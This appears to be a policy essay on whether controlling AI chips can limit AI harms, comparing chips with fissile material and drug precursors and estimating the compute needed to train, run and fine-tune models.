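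In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on precursors of methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. They judged 14 of the controls effective and 23 ineffective. The effects of the successful ones lasted from a few months to seven years. For example, after a 1989 US law required wholesalers to keep records, heroin prices rose 93 per cent and purity fell 40 per cent, and the shortage lasted two to five years. Cocaine prices rose 36 per cent after the same law, but supply recovered within a year or two. Nearly all the studies compare a market before and after a change, and in seven of them Giommoni and colleagues saw a high risk that something else had caused the result.

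Some controls failed because they targeted chemicals that producers were not using. Others affected only small operations, or failed because producers switched to new sources or routes. In one case, American production and exports of a close substitute for a controlled cocaine chemical surged before regulators restricted the substitute too.

Controls can also shift production from amateurs to organised criminals. In the Czech Republic, where small home producers once dominated, officials restricted sales of medicines used to make methamphetamine. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but organised crime and foreign groups became more involved.

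### Scoring the two materials

| Premise | Fissile material | Methamphetamine precursors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design can't be contained | Mostly true for a simple bomb; governments still guard the details | True |
| 2. Input is necessary | True, but a capable state can make its own | True of any one chemical only until producers change methods |
| 3. Supply can be held | Mostly, where inspectors have access | Briefly; new suppliers appear in other countries |
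| 4. Harm needs more than leaks | True so far for terrorists; doubtful for Iran, with over ten significant quantities missing | True just after a large cut, false once new supplies arrive |
| 5. Lawful users can bear it | True for highly enriched uranium; harder for enrichment itself | Partly; cold medicines and industrial chemicals have many buyers |
| What control achieved | Near-full replacement against terrorists, delay against states | Delay, usually of months or a few years |

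The two columns differ most on premise 2. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon can choose between uranium and plutonium, but both require a large plant that is hard to build, and nobody has found a third option that doesn't. A drug producer who loses access to a chemical can buy it from another country or change the method, and either takes less than a decade.

The size of the plant matters partly because large plants are easy to see and slow to build, but the size needed depends on the enrichment method. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, engineers found a better method that cut the electricity required from several times a city's use to the output of one generator. The difficulty of enriching uranium stopped nearly everyone from building a bomb in 1945 but far fewer by 1985, although the physics of the bomb had not changed. A government that relies on an input being hard to make has to keep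 reassessing how hard it is.

The less lawful demand there is for a material, the more an inspector learns from finding it. Civilians use highly enriched uranium mainly in some research reactors and in making medical isotopes, and several states are reducing even that, as the disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace reports. An unexplained kilogram is therefore alarming by itself, whereas inspectors need further evidence to show that a drum of industrial chemicals is meant for making drugs. Nuclear inspectors lose much of this advantage one step earlier in the supply chain, because power stations need low-enriched uranium and the plants that make it can also make highly enriched uranium. A state can therefore describe its enrichment programme as peaceful, as Iran always has.

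Demand for the two products also differs. When the price of methamphetamine tripled, so did the reward for anyone who could find a new source of chemicals, and there were millions of customers. Controlling drug precursors in effect makes it more profitable to evade the controls. Hardly anyone outside a few governments would pay for a centrifuge plant. Khan, who tried to make a business of it, is known to have supplied only Iran, Libya and North Korea in nearly 20 years.

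## Which inputs to AI are scarce

To build an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and chips. All five are necessary in some form, so premise 2 is at least roughly true of each. They differ much more in whether anybody can restrict their supply, which is premise 3.

| Input | Who holds it | Can people copy it? | How fast can supply grow? | Could a government withhold it? |
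|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Website owners, AI companies, anyone with a copy | Yes | Quickly; models can generate more | Only unpublished data |
| Algorithms | Labs, and everyone who reads their papers | Yes | A published discovery reaches everyone at once | Only while they stay secret |
| Skilled people | The people themselves | No, but AI can do some of their work | Slowly; training a researcher takes years | Partly, through visas |
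| Electricity | Utilities, and anyone with a generator | No | About two years for a very large site | On its own territory |
| Chips | A few makers and a few large owners | No | Fast for now, but new factories take years | Largely, if it controls a stage of production |

### Data, algorithms and people

All AI models need data, but hardly any depend on a particular dataset. Much of the text used in training comes from the public internet, where anyone can collect it. Developers can get more by paying people to write and label examples or by generating it with other models. According to Sastry and colleagues, the industry of people writing and labeling examples was worth about $5 billion in 2023. A government could still guard unpublished data, such as records from its weapons laboratories. That might keep a model from learning one dangerous subject, but it would not make the model less capable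 in general.

In AI, algorithms are the copyable design, and governments have a poor record of containing them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Companies have lately done more than governments to keep algorithms secret. In 2023, OpenAI published much less about how it built GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2 in 2019. But a secret method stays scarce only until another lab discovers it or an employee who knows it changes jobs.

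Nobody can copy a skilled researcher, and a researcher who works for one lab isn't working for another. Governments can influence where researchers live by granting or refusing visas, but in a free country they can't do much more than that. They would also struggle to measure researchers' ability, since citation counts are a poor guide to what someone could build. Researchers can withhold their own work, as Google's employees showed when their protests led the company to give up Project Maven, a US military contract, but a government can't count on employees choosing to do this.

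The shortage of researchers may also be turning into a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. If agents can do more of the research, a lab that can't hire enough people can run more copies of a model instead, which takes more chips.

### Electricity

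Electricity is a good way to find a large AI data centre but a poor way to stop one. Earlier, 150,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed needed about 20 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips do. The whole site would therefore need about

150,000 × 700 watts × 2 = 210 megawatts,

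or enough for some 200,000 American homes. Kemp's small enrichment plant, by comparison, could run on one diesel generator. A utility would certainly notice a new customer of that size, and its government could refuse the connection. But most countries generate far more than 210 megawatts, so a government that wanted such a site could power it, and no other government could cut off the supply.

Power can still slow construction. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a data centre of about a gigawatt takes roughly two years to build. But chips seem to be scarcer. According to a Korean news report, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, told investors in October that demand exceeded supply even after it had allowed for its customers' finances and power supplies. It had sent teams to the United States to check. TSMC has an interest in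 saying that demand is strong, but it also has reason to judge demand correctly, because it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion this year, largely on new capacity that would stand idle if its customers had no electricity.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain. They rate each input on these four properties. Compute scores "high" on all four and is the only input to score "high" on any. The ratings are their own judgements, and are more convincing for some properties than for others.

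Large clusters of chips are detectable. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts in 2023. But most large data centres contain ordinary servers, and a satellite photograph doesn't show whether a building holds AI chips or what its machines are computing. Sastry and colleagues add that somebody could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, or might learn to spread training across many smaller sites. Inspectors would need to go inside, as they do at uranium plants, and see records of what the chips had been doing. Small-scale use is much harder to find, because a few chips running a published model could be in almost any office.

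Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can disconnect a user. Most AI development happens on rented chips, so the companies that own them can turn customers away and expel any hackers they detect. A government shares this power only if it can give the holder orders. Once a company has sold a chip abroad, the buyer decides who uses it.

Anyone can count chips and look up their speeds, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and on how fast it communicates with other chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured in 8-bit operations, while its capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also accounts for memory and communication speed, grew 4.6-fold. A government that tracked only operations per second would have missed much of the growth. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because a kilogram of uranium-235 is the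 same from one year to the next.

Sastry and colleagues list further limits of their own. Specialised models can be dangerous without using much compute, and controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own supply. Hardware and algorithms also keep improving. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. After five years at that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost

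$100 million ÷ 1.49⁵ ≈ $14 million,

even if nobody found a better algorithm. This makes it hard to choose a limit on training compute and keep it. If a government leaves the limit where it is, the rule gradually covers start-ups and perhaps universities, which weakens premise 5. If it raises the limit to spare them, it also permits the models that it originally wanted to control. Better algorithms make the choice harder still, because they let people build the same model below the old limit. The paper recommends excluding small-scale computing from controls and reviewing periodically which chips they cover, but no review can avoid this choice.

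### From a Dutch machine to a data centre

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, is the most important for premise 3. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees and spend a year or longer designing a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank IAPS. They then send files describing the chip's physical layout to a factory, or *fab*. TSMC's fabs make nearly all leading AI chips.

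The fab builds circuits on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon typically 30 centimetres across. It needs an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine for the finest patterns, which uses light to print features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which weigh 165 tons. The finished wafer is cut into *logic dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

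A logic die is no use for AI without memory that supplies it with data quickly enough. Three companies make almost all of this *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC then mounts the logic and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a step called *advanced packaging*. TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. The chips then go into servers in data centres, and many of the data centres' owners rent them out.

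The memory shares below come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and they add up to 101% because of rounding. Most of the other figures come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* and its other estimates.

| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | All EUV machines |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of advanced capacity |
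| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Packaging | TSMC | Leading AI chips depend on it |
| Design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Nvidia: over 66% of computing capacity, late 2025 |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of computing capacity together, late 2025 |

Company rankings within a stage can change quickly. Bernstein analysts estimated from Korean export figures that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*). This hardly matters to a government that wants to control memory, because the same three companies in South Korea and the United States still make nearly all of it.

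Chip design is becoming less concentrated. Shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A government that relied only on Nvidia's sales records would miss these chips. But Google, Amazon and AMD use TSMC, as Nvidia does, so a new designer is usually another customer of the same manufacturer. The main exception is Huawei, which designed roughly 6 per cent of the AI chips sold in 2025. It has used a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

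### The stage that limits output

Logic, memory and packaging follow the rule of fixed proportions, like guns and rounds. If each is counted by the number of finished chips it would be enough for, then

output (chips) = min(logic, memory, packaging).

The input that limits AI chip output has changed over the past two years. Packaging was the limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and memory then became the constraint.

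Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced logic chips. Phone and computer makers used most of the remaining logic chips. AI companies that needed more logic chips could therefore outbid other buyers, whereas more HBM had to come from new production.

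In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027, and later reports fit that forecast. In October, SK hynix announced an operating margin of 80 per cent, and it has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to Hsiao (2026) in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*. The research firm TrendForce expects contract prices for memory, including HBM, to rise another 15 to 20 per cent in the fourth quarter, as 박 (2026) reported on 1 December in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가*. Memory is probably still the tightest stage, but the others are nearly as tight. TSMC expects its supply to be tighter in 2027 than it is now, and newer AI chips will need more of TSMC's most advanced logic.

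ASML can't keep up with demand either. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. ASML now says its planned capacity will not fully meet demand in either year, according to *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026). Makers of both logic and memory chips use its machines, so a shortage could eventually limit the supply of both.

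Building a new chip factory is slow even for TSMC, the company with the most experience. TSMC has just announced another fab in Taiwan for advanced logic and plans to start mass production there in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of its October call with investors. A country that had lost access to TSMC would have to build fabs without TSMC's staff, and perhaps without ASML's machines.

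TSMC has historically increased its total capacity by less than 10 per cent a year. AI computing has grown much faster because designers get more computation from each wafer and because AI has taken a larger share of the wafers. That share can grow only about eightfold from 12 per cent of advanced logic, even if AI displaces every other product, including phone chips.

### Controlling the machine, the factory or the chip

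A government can try to control finished AI chips, but controls earlier in the supply chain might work better. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A chip can cost as much as a car and is small enough to carry, which makes it attractive to smugglers. The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make advanced chips are large and hard to install without the knowledge of their maker, ASML, which has only a few customers.

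Chipmaking machines also matter for longer than the chips themselves. Epoch AI found that for leading designs, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Someone who obtains a working fab can make new chips every month instead of relying on a smuggled stock that is ageing.

People can steal and copy a chip's design files, but the files alone are not enough to make the chip. In this respect chips are far more like enriched uranium than like gunpowder. Yamagami needed only instructions and ordinary ingredients. Someone with Nvidia's files would still need advanced machines, very pure materials, and many people who know how to run a fab, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains. Much of that knowledge comes from experience and is not in any file.

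Controls on chipmaking machines work slowly, because fabs keep using the machines they already have. They also affect more than AI. A country that can't buy EUV machines loses the ability to make advanced phone chips as well as AI chips, and AI accounted for only about an eighth of advanced logic in 2025. Machine controls can prevent a country from making its own chips, but they can't stop a particular company from buying chips made by others. Controls on finished chips can distinguish between buyers, at least until the buyers resell them.

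High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the best compromise. AI companies buy nearly all of it, so restricting it would do little direct harm to anyone else, much as restricting highly enriched uranium hardly affects power stations. Production also seems hard to expand quickly, since the shortage continues even though customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Packaging is just as specific to AI, but TSMC's fivefold expansion in two years suggests that packaging capacity is easier to add, at least for a company that already knows how.

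The supply chain runs through several countries, and a chip needs every stage, so one government can sometimes block production on its own. The Dutch government could in principle stop the sale of every new EUV machine, but that would do little about a country that already had enough of them, or about chips already on sale. The United States has so far restricted chips, memory and manufacturing equipment together. IFP, an American think tank, credits the equipment controls with preventing Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale.

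### The chips already sold

A control on new sales leaves people with the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million H100s' worth was running. The number of physical chips sold was also about 20 million, some much faster than an H100 and others much slower. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, down from roughly sixfold a year in 2023.

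Epoch AI's estimates don't yet give a total for the end of 2026, but if both sales and the stock grow 2.5-fold this year, it will be about

20 million × 2.5 = 50 million H100e.

About 30 million of these would be less than a year old. The stock would then equal around 20 months of sales at this year's average rate. That is less than the two to ten years' worth of ammunition that American civilians may own, but chips, unlike rounds, are reusable.

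If all chip sales stopped at the end of 2026 and every chip lasted exactly five years, only chips sold before 2024 would have worn out by the end of 2028. The Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e in Epoch AI's data, so the world would have lost only about 3 per cent of its computing power in two years. It would have lost 40 per cent by the end of 2030 and the rest during 2031. Real chips would not all fail on schedule, and nobody is sure how long they last, but the computing power would still take years to run out.

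Stopping sales would have a much larger effect on growth. Without a ban, the stock would reach about 125 million H100e by the end of 2027 at the recent growth rate, and more than 300 million a year later. A ban is therefore less useful against models that developers can already train than against models that need more chips than anyone has today.

Even then, the leading labs could expand for a while by taking over chips that other people use now. By Epoch AI's best guess, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had less than 4 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, or at most a quarter of what was running. They could rent more by outbidding other customers, and use a larger share of what they had for training.

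To limit the existing stock of chips, a government has to regulate how people use them as well as who buys them. This is easier because five American companies own most of the capacity and could act as gatekeepers by checking what their customers run. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. US rules could therefore reach most of the world's compute without a treaty.

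They would not reach the other 28 per cent, which would be about 14 million H100e if the shares have stayed the same. Even a much smaller gap matters more as the stock grows. Barnett worried about one per cent of chips going untracked, which was 150,000 H100e when the stock was 15 million. With a stock of 50 million, one per cent would be 500,000 H100e, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

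## How many chips it takes to train a model and to run one

Half a million untracked H100-equivalents could be a serious gap in the controls or an irrelevant one, depending on what their owner wants to do. Training a model from scratch, running one that somebody else trained, and adapting one to a new purpose take very different numbers of chips. Premise 4, that the harm needs more of the input than people can get despite the controls, can therefore be true of one activity and false of another.

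### Training from scratch

Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, again at 40 per cent of their peak speed. In a day, one chip gets through

10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips working for 100 days. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about five times as much computation, according to Epoch AI, and would need about 145,000 chips for the same 100 days.

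A smuggler with 500 H100s would need nearly 16 years to finish the smaller run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. With all of them, it could have finished the same run in under two days. Premise 4 therefore holds well for training as long as the leaks are small and scattered, but it is much weaker against a government that could gather one per cent of the world's chips in one place.

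The 10²⁶ figure is only an example, and a good model may take less. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used for K3. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, guesses that the company has at least several thousand chips of the H100's generation or the equivalent. If it ran 5,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of the example. The chip count, running time and speed are all guesses, but better algorithms do keep lowering the amount of computation a developer needs.

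### Running one copy

K3 has 2.78 trillion weights, but it uses only about 104 billion of them for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. At two operations per weight, a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do the arithmetic for nearly 2,000 tokens a second. Memory is the harder problem because different tokens use different weights, so the machine has to keep all 2.78 trillion in memory and move the right ones to the processors in time.

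imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) describes what this takes. The Belgian chip research institute tested K3 in July, within two weeks of Moonshot's announcement. Its copy of the weights took up 1.4 terabytes, or about half a byte per weight. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, which left no room for the model to work in, so imec used eight of the newer B300s, with 2.3 terabytes. Somebody with only H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, would need 18 of them just to hold the file.

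The server handled 16 coding sessions at once. The median task took 38 minutes, and imec puts K3 at roughly eight times slower than Anthropic's Claude Code, the commercial service it used for comparison. But K3 solved 86 per cent of the tasks, against 62.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. imec warns that some of the tasks may have been in K3's training data, so the lead may not be real. Even if K3 is only about as good as Opus 4.8, eight chips are enough to run a very capable model.

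Epoch AI's sales figures imply that a chip of this generation has the computing power of about 2.4 H100s, so the server has about 19 H100e. The training run in the example used about 1,500 times as much hardware for more than three months. Sastry and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost $100 million. At the rental rate behind that estimate, a week on the K3 server would cost about $4,600. Actual prices differ, but a small criminal gang could probably afford them. Premise 4 is therefore false for running one copy of a published model.

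### Adapting a model

A developer who *fine-tunes* a model starts with finished weights and trains them a little further, for instance to make the model better at law or to remove its safeguards. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, three times as many as running the model. Suppose somebody trains K3 on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each and goes through them five times. The run then takes

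6 × 104 billion × 50 million ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or a little less than one chip-day. At the rental price above, that is about $35 of computing. In practice memory dominates again, since the developer needs a machine that can hold K3 plus some working space, but only for a short time. Smaller models are easier still. In 2023 the researchers who invented a method called QLoRA fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a single chip in 24 hours.

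Other kinds of further training take much more compute. OpenAI appears to have made its o1 model by training GPT-4o, an earlier model, to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main training stage. Scores on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent, though some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before it answered. A tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would still need 2,900 chips for 100 days. Chip controls might therefore hinder someone who wants to turn K3 into a substantially better model, though they can do almost nothing to stop someone from stripping its safeguards.

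### From one session to a million

One server can share a single copy of the weights among several *sessions* (separate conversations or tasks), so a thousand users don't need a thousand copies. At imec's rate of 16 sessions per server, a thousand K3 sessions need 63 servers, or 504 chips. A million sessions need 500,000 chips, or about 1.2 million H100e, which is not far below OpenAI's total computing capacity a year ago.

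Larger installations are more efficient. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model about a third of K3's size, when it runs in racks of 72 connected chips. The output depends heavily on how much text comes with each request. The 3.4 million Nvidia chips in the estimate could together produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000, which is closer to what a coding agent handles. If a session averages 35 tokens a second, the numbers of chips needed are roughly as follows.

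| Model and type of work | 1,000 sessions | 1 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| K3, coding, separate eight-chip servers (imec) | 504 | 500,000 |
| K2.6, 128,000 tokens in view, large racks | 240 | 240,000 |
| K2.6, 25,000 tokens in view, large racks | 20 | 20,000 |
| K2.6, 8,000 tokens in view, large racks | 6 | 6,000 |

The smallest figures are shares of a rack, because six chips alone would not be that efficient. The K2.6 figures also come from a model of the hardware, though Epoch AI adjusted it to match 111 real test runs.

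The world is building enough chips for far more sessions than this. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory shipments to estimate how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run, counting each session running without a break as one agent. The full report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates 33 million to 171 million agents for today's best models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open-weight model, the central estimate is 1.9 billion.

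### Which harms a shortage of chips can still limit

If one session is enough to cause the harm, chip controls come too late once the weights are public. Examples include the pathogen design that worried Sastry and colleagues and finding one serious flaw in a widely used program. Some harms that seem to need many sessions at once only need many attempts, which a patient person can make one after another. At 38 minutes a task, imec's server would finish about 600 tasks a day, so somebody who expected to need 10,000 attempts to find a flaw would be done in 17 days.

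There is no sign yet of a wave of such attacks. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026, before and after K3's release, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But a poll would miss a few very serious attacks on companies or governments, and K3 had been out for only two months. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models, so attackers may not yet have had the most useful tools.

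Chips matter much more when the harm requires many AI agents working at once. A government that wanted agents to read a whole population's messages, or a company that wanted to automate AI research with millions of them, could not do it on one server. Mass fraud falls in between. Phone calls are short, so the last row of the table probably applies, and a million simultaneous calls would take about 6,000 chips. If a chip costs as much as a car, almost no gang could afford that many, but a single rack could still handle about 12,000 calls at once.

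The limit also depends on how well a government controls the rest of the supply. If one per cent of an estimated 50 million H100e leaked, that would be about 210,000 current-generation chips. They could run around 400,000 K3 coding sessions at imec's rate, or about 36 million short conversations with K2.6. A leak that size would remove most of the limit on fraud, but whoever held the chips would still be far behind a country with the other 99 per cent.

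Even without a law, prices make large-scale criminal use of models a little harder. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold. Anyone who wants hundreds of thousands of sessions for a criminal scheme has to outbid lawful customers for the chips, but the price hardly matters to someone who needs one server for a week.

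### When a gaming card is enough

Eventually, even the single server is unnecessary. Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on an RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, with the best models of any size. The small models performed as well as the best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model that the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on the science test that Epoch AI used for o1. The full version of o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier.

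Epoch AI says the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. imec's results support that. The model imec could fit on a single chip solved about a third of the 64 coding tasks, while the frontier model solved 40 of them.

The data on gaming cards also end in August 2025, and models have changed a lot since. K3 would need 44 of these cards just to hold its weights. The newest figures cover open-weight models of any size. On Epoch AI's overall measure of ability, the best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. An ability may therefore be available to anyone with a server after about four months, but take several more to reach an ordinary gaming computer.

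That interval is probably the most a government can gain by controlling data-centre chips after a release. Gaming cards would be much harder to control because shops sell them to huge numbers of ordinary buyers. Premises 3 and 5 therefore have the same problem as they did with ammunition.

### How chips differ from powder

A limit on gunpowder caps the total number of shots, but chips are reusable, so a limit on chips caps only how much their owner can do per day. If imec's server continued to complete 600 tasks a day for five years, it would complete about 1.1 million tasks on the same eight chips.

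Powder also has to be where the gun is, whereas someone in one country can run K3 on a server in another. This makes border controls on chips easier to get around, and is why US export law has had trouble with rented chips. The owner of the chips can stop a customer from using them, which no powder shop can do, but has a strong incentive to find customers because unused chip time can't be sold later. Companies running models for their own developers use their chips only 15 to 22 per cent of the time on average, according to data cited by imec. A government that wanted to stop misuse of published models would have to watch this spare capacity as well as the large cloud companies.

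Every shot needs new powder, while a developer uses the compute for training only once, however many people use the weights. But running the model also takes compute, and the total grows with use. By simple arithmetic, 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for K3 to process about 480 trillion tokens. All the world's AI services together process about 440 trillion a day, according to an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View that Epoch AI cites. Many of those tokens come from smaller models, but a popular model can easily use more compute after its release than its training did.

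## How better algorithms reduce the chips needed

Premise 4 holds well for training at the moment, since a smuggler with 500 H100s would need nearly 16 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But every year developers find ways to train an equally good model with less computation, so the same 500 chips become more useful even if the smuggler never gets more.

### How long the requirement takes to fall

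Suppose that efficiency grows *a*-fold a year. A model of a given ability then needs 1/a as much compute after one year, 1/a² after two, and 1/a^t after t years. The requirement has fallen by a factor F when

a^t = F, or t = ln F ÷ ln a.

The earlier formula for how long a cut in chips delays a developer also applies to the smuggler. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so a smuggler with 500 H100s could get the same result in that time only after better algorithms cut the compute needed 58-fold. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, that takes ln 58 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.7 years.

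| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Tenfold fall | 58-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 6-fold | Many tests combined on one scale | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 16-fold | Models from 2023 to 2025, median | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | Models from 2023 to 2025, weighted average | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |

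The highest rate is 20 times the lowest, but the waiting times differ by less than a factor of four because they depend on the logarithm of the rate. Even at the lowest rate, the smuggler could train the model in under four years.

Falling chip prices make this worse. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and a dollar also buys 49 per cent more computing each year, the cost of training a given model falls about ninefold a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $140,000 after three years.

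### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate is the oldest estimate. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at *pre-training*, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

The sixfold rate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted a measure of ability that would outlast any single test, because models soon get nearly everything right on an old test and hardly anything right on a new one. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows

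score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test, and then estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given ability was falling.

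The rates of 16 and 60 come from an informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. The analyst grouped models by test score and, in each group, drew a line through those that had set a new record for low training compute. Training compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some go through only two or three models.

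Epoch AI says that ludicrous results like the last one make it trust the method less. But the statistical approaches have problems too. One falsely assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. None of the published estimates fully captures improvements in the later stages of training. Epoch AI's best guess for progress across all stages is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

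The estimates also differ because they measure different things. The two highest rates measure *catch-up*, or how quickly somebody can match an existing model. Catching up is easier than getting there first because followers know that it can be done and can often train on the leader's answers. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the computation. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the tests, which makes catch-up look faster than it is. The high rates are therefore more relevant to a smuggler who wants last year's best model than to a developer trying to build something new.

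The high estimates of algorithmic progress are hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their designs aren't that different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, including text generated by other models, so "algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name for it.

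*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical. It puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, or roughly 30 per cent a year, not counting the two biggest changes of the period. One of its checks is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving could break down as follows:

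6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but the example shows that the total saving can be large without a yearly rate of 10-fold or 60-fold.

If data explain most of the gain, chip controls may remain effective somewhat longer than the table suggests. Anyone can use a published algorithm, but leading labs spend billions of dollars on data they keep private. A smuggler would have to pay for similar data or get it by distilling somebody else's model, and distillation has turned out to be fairly cheap.

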